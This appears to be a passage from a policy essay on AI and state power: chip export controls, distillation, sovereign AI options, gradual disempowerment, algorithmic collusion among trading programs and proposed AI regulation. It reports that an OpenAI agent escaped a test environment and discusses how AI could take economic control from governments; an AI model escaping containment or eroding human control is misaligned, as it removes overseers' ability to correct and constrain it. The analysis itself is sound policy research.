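With these chips and their own, Chinese companies have stayed close to the best American models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. American companies may have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models, so the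 gap between laboratories is probably larger.

The lag is longer in some fields. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for an earlier version in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, down from six to ten months in its previous tests. The two bodies use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened.

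The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. If the best models improved twice as fast, a four-month lag would equal 16 points.

The controls therefore limited China's computing capacity much more than the quality of its best models. Companies still need chips after training to run experiments and serve users. A laboratory with a twelfth of its rival's chips might match its rival's model three months later but be unable to run enough copies of its own. Because Chinese laboratories used smuggled and rented American chips, Kimi's scores are poor evidence of what those laboratories could do if the controls were fully enforced.

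Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the effect of stricter enforcement. It compares computing capacity in the United States with all the capacity Chinese companies can use, including rented chips.

| American capacity as a multiple of Chinese firms' | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with renting through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
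| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Opponents of strict controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that a ban pushes China to make its own chips. If strict enforcement made the difference between slow and fast growth in Chinese production, a rough calculation from Rhodium's estimates puts the 2030 multiple at 5 with or without it. The United States would have gained a larger lead for a few years and lost its Chinese customers. But Beijing already discourages companies from using American chips and would probably continue if Washington relaxed its rules, so the controls are unlikely to account for all of the difference in growth.

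### Learning from a rival's answers

Chinese companies can also learn from American models without owning American chips, through distillation. A company sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A million answers of 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) each come to two billion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, they cost $40,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

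Companies often distil their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. According to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, three American security agencies, including the FBI, had acted against distillation by Chinese companies by late October 2026. Some critics had concluded that the breakthroughs of open models came from distillation.

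Moonshot credits the improvement in its earlier model, Kimi K3, to its own changes in architecture and training methods. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. These points are a fair reply to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation alone, but they do not rule out a large contribution from it. Moonshot could have collected answers before then, and a company can both invent a better architecture and distil.

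Blocking distillation is harder than blocking chips because a seller has to show customers its model's answers, and a customer can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. American companies can limit the damage by hiding the model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. Together with the November rule and tighter enforcement against smuggling, these defences could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

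### What China can withhold

China has its own export controls. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation system that TikTok uses. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business, which President Trump was then demanding.

China can't recall the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from the computers that already hold them, but it could stop Moonshot from publishing the next version. A country that relied on Chinese models would then fall further behind each month.

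The Chinese government has also shown that it can block a company's sale to a foreign buyer even after the company has moved abroad. Chinese entrepreneurs founded Manus, which makes AI agents, and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion, but China blocked the deal (Bris, *From the J Curve to the L Curve*). Beijing could still pressure the founders because they were Chinese citizens and the company's technology had originated in China. The decision keeps know-how from an American company, but it also gives ambitious founders a reason to start their next company outside China.

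### A country that owns none of the stages

Suppose a country doesn't design or make chips or train leading models. Its government wants to use AI in tax offices, hospitals and courts, and to keep using it during a dispute with Washington or Beijing. Its offices send models 10 billion tokens a day and receive 2 billion back.

The government could rent a closed American model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives prices that imply $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million received for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. The government would pay $80,000 a day, or about $29 million a year, and would need no computers of its own. But the provider could end the service within minutes, whether or not Washington ordered it to. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024, although American law did not require it.

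Kimi costs half as much through Moonshot's own service, but using it exposes the government to a Chinese cutoff instead. To avoid both risks, the government has to run the model's weights on servers in its own country. Two billion tokens a day averages about 23,000 a second, with perhaps 70,000 at busy times. If a server costs $400,000 and produces 5,000 tokens a second, the government needs 14 servers, which cost $5.6 million. Output per server varies widely, and electricity, staff and spares would add to the cost, but the total could still be well below $29 million a year.

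An open-weight model also gives users something to build on that the provider cannot change or shut down, according to The Decoder's account of the British institute's work, *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. This is also dangerous, because nobody can withdraw the model from criminals. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A government that defends its networks only with open-weight models would face attackers with the same tools, and some with better ones.

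Building large computing capacity is much more expensive. Huang said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 to 60 billion, so a 100-megawatt one would cost about $5 to 6 billion. A centre that size would let the country train useful models and sell computing to its own companies, but not compete with Colossus 2.

| Option | Cost in this example | Quality | After a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
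| Rent a closed model | About $29 million a year | The best available | Service stops at once |
| Run an open-weight model at home | $5.6 million for servers, plus running costs | About three months behind, or six to seven in cybersecurity | The current model keeps working, but new versions and chips may not arrive |
| Build 100 megawatts | $5 to 6 billion | Depends on the models it runs or trains | Installed chips keep working, but the country can't easily add or replace them |

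The November rule gives reason to doubt that building is enough for countries that follow Bris's advice to "build or be ruled". According to Nanos and colleagues, within weeks Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI servers bound for four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put loans for some data centres on hold. The rule largely exempts buyers with American headquarters, so Malaysia can still host an American company's data centre without a licence for each shipment, but a Malaysian company needs Washington's permission to buy the same chips.

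For most governments, the best protection is probably to rent closed models for work that can be interrupted, and keep enough servers at home to run an open-weight model for work that can't. In a cutoff, such a country would fall back on a model about three months behind the closed ones instead of losing the whole service. This works only if its officials have tested the switch beforehand. It may also suit these governments' preferences. Alex Pentland writes in Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026) that most smaller countries prefer focused systems for trade, banking and public services to the largest American models, and that some hope to share the cost with other mid-sized states. He relies partly on private conversations with leaders, whose preferences may change once they know the cost.

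The government also has to deal with companies whose interests differ from those of their home states. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that states and AI companies both strengthen and weaken each other. States support companies with subsidies and favourable rules, but weaken them with fines and export controls. Companies supply states with surveillance, weapons and growth, but weaken them by relocating to avoid regulation or by making a country depend on them. DeepSeek, for example, strengthens the Chinese state by censoring topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and supplying government services. Technology made up 17.7 percent of Singapore's GDP in 2024, and Singh and Reuel suggest that such dependence lets companies deter strict rules by threatening to leave.

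Their case studies cover only the United States, the EU, China and Russia, and they offer no way to measure how much power either side gains. A country outside that group usually has to deal with the company and its home government together. If it fines an American cloud provider, Washington may take the provider's side, and if Washington orders a cutoff, the provider will almost certainly obey. But the companies also want foreign customers. Nvidia and other American firms opposed the three-tier plan of 2025, and their lobbying helped lift limits on more than a hundred countries, few of which could have removed them alone.

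## Whether AI systems could take economic control from states

A government that rents its AI from abroad can lose the service, but it still decides what to use it for. Some researchers expect states to lose much more. They argue that the company or country with the best AI could grow so fast that other states' economic decisions stop mattering, or that governments and firms could hand decisions to AI systems until they can't take them back. Financial regulators are more immediately worried that many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as trading or buying with little human direction) will react alike and move money before anyone can respond.

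These arguments need separate evidence because they describe different ways a government could lose economic control. A dominant company could make demands, and the government could bargain with it, but a crowd of trading agents has nobody in charge to bargain with.

### How a short lead could become a large one

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that the total mental work done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI can do most of what researchers do, they expect a century of technological progress in under ten years. Robots would then take over physical work, including building more robots. In their example, a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so it does $250,000 of work a year. After $25,000 for electricity and upkeep, it pays for itself in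 less than six months, and its owner can buy another.

If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. If growth itself keeps speeding up, the gap widens. MacAskill and Moorhouse show this with a toy formula for output at time *t*:

E(t) = e^(t^n)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and growth speeds up if *n* is above 1. A leader that is *c* units of time further along the same path produces e^((t+c)^n), so:

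leader's output / follower's output = e^((t+c)^n − t^n)

With *n* = 1, the exponent is always *c*, so the ratio never changes. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the exponent is 2*t* + 1, so the ratio rises quickly.

| Time *t* | Follower's output | Leader's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 |

The follower still reaches every level one period after the leader, so it never falls further behind in time. If growth eventually hits a ceiling, the follower catches up one period later. Even at a ratio of 148, the leader therefore gains lasting control only if it uses its temporary advantage to hold the follower back. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might do this by, for example, buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, filing patents on a huge scale or building solar farms in space.

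The result depends on *n* staying above 1 for long enough, and we can't work out from the formula whether it will. Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt that it will. If AI did 80 percent of the work on a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only five times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

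### Trade and copying

The formula also leaves out trade and copying. Tom Davidson considers both in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), although he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. In his model a larger economy grows faster, because it can spend more on AI and robots:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

*Y₀* is output at the start and *k* sets how fast output grows. With *k* = 0.001, an economy of 60 starts out growing at 6 percent a year and an economy of 40 at 4 percent. The larger economy's share of their combined output rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after ten years and 93 percent after sixteen. Less than a year later the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

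Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could leave the others behind. He thinks this is possible because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70 percent. The leader would also have to accept lower output for a while, since no country makes everything it needs. American chipmakers, for instance, would have to replace ASML's lithography machines.

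Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Foreign buyers can take a robot apart, or train their own models on an American model's answers. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to German factories, which would then build the new machines in Germany. He thinks the leading country could probably still outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its own companies from spreading the technology. In his view, the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls so that together they outgrow authoritarian countries.

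In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a critic argued that people copy at human speed. If the leader advanced 100 times faster than normal, a company that needed a year to copy a machine would end up with one a century out of date. Davidson replied that followers would use AI to copy too. His answer fits present conditions better, since anyone can download Chinese models about three months behind the best American ones. But he accepted that a six-month gap might be too long if AI were improving very fast. He also pointed out that governments could tax factories on their soil, whoever supplied the AI.

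A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one that owns $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it in time, the company would have to double its capital every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Davidson previously estimated that such capital would initially take about a year to double, so the same growth would take nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

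A company could overrule a small government with less than half the world's output. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an "AI black hole", in which governments competing for power exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies use this advantage to absorb other industries such as energy and logistics. They could then punish a country by withdrawing the systems its economy runs on, much as a national strike would. Carvalho treats this as an unlikely extreme, and it depends on rivals being unable to catch up cheaply. Still, this version of the argument has the most precedent. American technology companies have already cut off judges in The Hague, although they did so because of US sanctions and not to pursue their own aims.

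### From delegated work to delegated decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that begins when firms replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. It requires neither a dominant company nor an AI that seeks power. AI systems can work without rest, and firms can copy them when they need more. They are also exempt from the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers. As people come to expect to be replaced, they invest less in their own skills, which makes them easier to replace.

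Wages pay for most of what households buy. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, companies earn less from serving people and more from serving other companies' AI operations. People could still be better off than today even as they lose influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy.

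Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, which has given people leverage. A government that ruins its workers loses revenue, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence, as well as elections, has kept states fairly responsive to their citizens. If taxes come from AI profits and machines do the policing, a government loses much less by neglecting its people.

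The obvious remedies could then make matters worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, households can spend again, but they rely on the government for money while it no longer needs them for tax revenue. AI companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Elections may continue even as ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

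Much of this argument is about citizens losing control over the state. A government with automated police and a few large AI companies to tax might have more effective control over its economy than any government has today. The government itself loses control when its officials can no longer judge or replace the AI systems they use.

For example, suppose a tax office replaces 10,000 inspectors with an AI system. The minister keeps the legal power to switch the system off, but has less effective control as the former inspectors retire or forget how to do the job. If the office can train only 1,000 inspectors a year, returning to the old method would take ten years, and the government would collect less tax in the meantime.

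Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control, because people can reverse it as long as they keep the right to decide, a workable replacement and institutions that can change the arrangement. This is a good test, and the tax office would pass it if it kept enough inspectors with up-to-date skills. Competition gives governments a reason not to keep such backups, because spare inspectors cost money every year and a slower human commander may lose a battle.

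### What wages and oil money suggest

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour's share of income should fall early in the process. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that 2026 was on track to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929. This measure isn't comparable with the 60 percent above, which includes some self-employed earnings. Employees' share was about 58 percent in 1970 and fell for decades before AI could do office work, so AI can explain only a small part of the decline since then.

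The American government also still relies on people for its revenue. Personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, and corporate income tax about 11 percent. This reliance could shrink even while workers grow richer. For example, if an economy's output of 100 is split evenly between wages and profits, a government that taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent collects 15 from wages and 10 from profits, so workers provide 60 percent of revenue. If output triples and labour's share falls to 20 percent, total wages rise from 50 to 60, but workers then provide 18 of the 66 in revenue, or about 27 percent.

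Some oil-exporting countries have been in a similar position for decades. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their governments rely on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens. Kuwait gives its citizens public jobs and cheap fuel and charges them no personal income tax, but in 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich from oil while most people stayed poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it remains one, with high taxes and a large public savings fund.

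Researchers disagree about whether resource wealth generally makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. The record therefore shows that governments with income other than taxes can neglect their people, but not that they usually will. Norway's experience suggests that the institutions in place before the money arrives matter a great deal.

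Economic usefulness is also a poor guide to who has political power. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose economies could not run without them, yet they have no vote. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but receive a large share of public spending, partly because so many of them vote. However, all of these governments still need human soldiers and police, as every state in history has, so past cases can't refute the most worrying part of the argument.

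### Trading programs that learn not to compete

Experiments with trading programs show how AI systems can produce a result that nobody chose. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several AI traders are given an asset's true value. Other investors trade for reasons unrelated to that value, and a market maker sets the price. When the AI traders buy heavily, the price rises towards the true value and their profit per share shrinks. As a group they earn most by trading cautiously, but each could gain by trading more aggressively than the others.

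Each trader used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. Leaving out the part that accounts for future profits, the rule is:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

The trading programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they settled on cautious trading and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. When there was little random trading and other investors did little to correct prices, the programs learned to all trade aggressively for a while if the price moved far from its usual level. This made it unprofitable for any one of them to abandon cautious trading.

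In noisier markets, the trading programs became cautious by mistake. Suppose aggressive trading earns 12 on average and cautious trading earns 10. If a program gives its latest result half the weight in its estimate (α = 0.5), a single unlucky loss of 20 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading from 12 to −4. The program switches to cautious trading and never corrects the estimate, because it no longer trades aggressively. Aggressive strategies have more variable results, so programs abandon them after bad luck more often. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

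They present the work as a proof of concept. Their trading programs all used the same basic algorithm, which made collusion easier, and a real market has many more kinds of participant. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs made none. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but other investors lose money either way. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem harder for governments, because competition authorities usually have to prove one.

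### What AI agents trade and buy today

There is no reliable total for the capital that AI systems direct. A 2023 presentation by Dou and colleagues cites estimates from 2017 that algorithm-based hedge funds did about 27 percent of share trading and held over 30 percent of hedge-fund assets. Those figures are old, and many of the programs followed rules written by people. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of British financial firms, only 2 percent of AI uses made decisions entirely without people. That share has probably grown. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* notes that more firms intend to use advanced AI and that the risks could increase rapidly.

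For now, investment in AI companies affects capital markets more than AI systems themselves do. Big technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England thinks this borrowing makes the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

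Consumer agents have only just become widely available. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in October that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, CNA reported. Many of them may never let Muse buy anything, but even if all 10 million let it spend $100 a month, the total would be $12 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of American consumer spending.

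If an AI agent orders the wrong product or pays a criminal, even a small purchase raises legal questions about whether the customer agreed to the payment and who bears the loss. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said regulators still have to settle such questions, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

### When many agents sell at once

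Agents could destabilise a market while they still manage a minority of its money. Suppose that each 1 percent fall in a price leads them to sell enough to lower it by another *b* percent, which sets off more selling. The total fall is then:

total fall = first fall / (1 − b)

A 1 percent fall becomes 1.25 percent if *b* is 0.2 and 5 percent if *b* is 0.8. The more money follows the same signals, the closer *b* gets to 1. If *b* reaches 1, the price keeps falling until other buyers step in or someone stops the trading. British pension funds set off a spiral of this kind in 2022, and AI was not involved.

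AI could increase *b* if many firms use similar models and data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that agents reacting to similar information could increase volatility and make cash harder to obtain, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall said trading agents might also collude, as reported in Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The Bank has been simulating herding among agents, and described the simulations to members of parliament who had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

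The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the panic of March 2020, which may have been herding. But these funds were small, and people were also selling in panic.

Supervisors can't solve the problem by asking a person to approve every trade. Breeden made this point in June 2026 and added that existing rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind (Seers, 2026). However, authorities can respond quickly if they decide in advance how to respond. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The fall in the main futures market ended after the exchange's software automatically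 paused trading for five seconds. For most of the trading day, American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index drops by 7 percent.

Nothing automatically pauses a run on bank deposits or stablecoins. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023. AI agents that look for a safer account every hour could empty a bank even faster, before their owners have read the news. If the agents can also buy stablecoins, they could help savers get around capital controls.

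Firms can fail together even if their agents behave differently, because many depend on the same technology. If a hundred banks use one AI supplier, an attack on it can disrupt them all. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to monitor such risks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern", and he urged firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). In October the FSB published 12 recommended practices for financial firms that use AI, described in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026). The FSB cannot enforce them, so their effect depends on national regulators.

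### Courts, soldiers and power stations

States have physical advantages over AI companies. A data centre that uses as much power as a city can't be hidden or moved abroad overnight, the way money was in France in 1983. The government where it stands can refuse it a permit, cut off its electricity, tax it or send in the police. Dutch judges took away Wingtech's votes in Nexperia within days. Davidson expects governments to have strong security reasons to stop a company that was about to outgrow them.

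A state's advantage in force over AI companies protects the United States and China much better than it protects most other countries. A government that hosts neither the company nor its data centres can ban the service, but its economy then loses it. Even a powerful host may hesitate to act against a company that runs its hospitals and supplies its army. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls automated weapons could use them to seize power, so a state's advantage in force depends on who can give those weapons orders.

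AI can also make governments better at what they already do. Tax offices can use it to compare millions of records, and customs officers to look for smuggled chips in trade data. Researchers have used machine learning to estimate where anonymous stablecoin users live, which could help a finance ministry enforce its capital controls. Breeden wants central banks to use AI to supervise firms and test how they would cope with a crisis. These uses are a strong reply to the claim that states will lose economic control, but a much weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues. A government that needs fewer people to enforce its decisions also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

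The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the slower process of changing how organisations work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals, banks and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous tend to adopt new methods especially slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will remain in charge and that more of them will work supervising AI.

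If they are right, growth won't accelerate enough for a short lead to become overwhelming, and governments will have time to notice when delegation goes too far. Muse gained 10 million users in six weeks, which suggests that AI products can spread much faster than electric motors did. But setting up an agent takes minutes and commits the user to very little, while a ministry automating its decisions has to change laws, contracts and jobs. Competition will also make some organisations move faster than others. A court can wait ten years for a reliable system without losing cases to a rival court, but a trading firm that waits may lose its clients, and an army may lose a war. Finance and defence are therefore likely to delegate the most before anyone knows how to reverse that delegation.

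## Proposals to prevent concentrated economic control by AI systems and their owners

Companies that build AI face the same competitive pressure as the firms and armies that use it, and several of their leaders now want governments to set limits on all AI developers at once. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Other proposals would tax AI, separate the businesses of its owners, help smaller states share computing or restrict what AI agents may do. Many of these proposals would mostly strengthen the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, and would do less for governments that only buy those companies' services.

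### Limits on pace and capability

The most detailed plan by a company leader comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants a law that slows the most advanced companies. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. According to a newsletter account of the plan (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), the law would also hold back models that became more capable without matching gains in safety.

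The newest element is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose the next model takes 300 days of work at the old model's pace, and the new model doubles that pace. Without a wait, the company finishes in 150 days. If it must use the old model for the first 75 days, it has 225 days' worth of work left, which the new model does in 112.5 days, so the total is 187.5 days. In general:

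delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

The delay here is 37.5 days. If the new model made research ten times faster, the delay would be 67.5 days. The delay is therefore short when AI adds little to research and grows as AI contributes more.

Chinese companies would not have to wait. Their best open-weight model is about three months behind, so losing 37.5 days per generation could erase the American lead after three generations. Amodei proposes tightening export controls and seeking coordination with China on safety. Slower American releases would also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much. Meanwhile, in what it describes as experiments, Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. On the same assumptions, a 14-day wait sets it back only a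 week.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that such limits are needed to preserve individual agency and humanity's control over its own future. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

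perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it gives every correct piece a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to 1 in 2, its perplexity falls to 2.

A company can make a model much better at trading or hacking through later training that hardly changes its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many copies a company runs, so a firm could stay under the limit and still take over a large part of an industry. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a test environment, and that it lost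 ground to competitors as a result. That loss is a good argument for a common rule, but the companies have not yet agreed on one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of the US Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to enforce their rules.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Power over releases | Stage |
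|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July 2026 bill |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Must approve each advanced model | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies | Can block models that fail safety standards | Discussion draft |

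The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The government could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose an immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, companies would have until about the end of 2028.

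Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. However, the administration already puts some pressure on companies. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

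These plans would protect other countries from a dangerous model if it never left the laboratory, but would not give them a say in whether it is released. An American regulator that can hold back a model can also decide when foreigners get it, so licensing could give Washington another chokepoint.

### Do the companies want rules that keep rivals out?

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggested that large AI companies might want rules that block new competitors.

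The suspicion is reasonable, because testing costs don't rise in proportion to revenue. If audits, security and legal work cost $200 million a year, they take 0.4 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, and 40 percent at a challenger with $500 million. Amodei would exempt companies far from the frontier. This protects small firms, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it became a threat to the leading companies.

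Critics can also point to Anthropic's record in Washington. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to prevent. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

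That draft would have protected Anthropic from its regulator more than from its rivals. Amodei's November plan is stricter, and Anthropic's delay to its own next model is a sacrifice that a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to make. Regulatory capture is still a risk whatever his motives, because a regulator that depends on five companies for expertise will tend to see problems as they do. Publicly funding the tests, or charging fees that rise with revenue, would reduce the burden on challengers. Noah (2026) sensibly concludes in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* that the government should regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules.

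The proposals can also be judged by how they treat state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, which large companies often prefer. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, and Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum. California could therefore go further even if the companies weakened the federal rules.

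### Taxing AI where people use it

If AI lowers labour's share of income, governments lose much of what they can tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose to replace part of the loss with a token tax, a charge on the tokens that AI models process for their users. They take from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood a formula for the most that a government can raise from labour:

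maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* describes how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With *ε* = 1 and *α* = 40 percent, the maximum is 37.5 percent of GDP. If *α* rises to 80 percent, the maximum falls to about 17 percent.

The tax would be a percentage of the bill and would go to the country where the user lives, so a company could not avoid it by moving a data centre to a tax haven. It would apply only to AI companies above a revenue threshold, and only to final consumption, because taxing what companies buy from each other would discourage investment.

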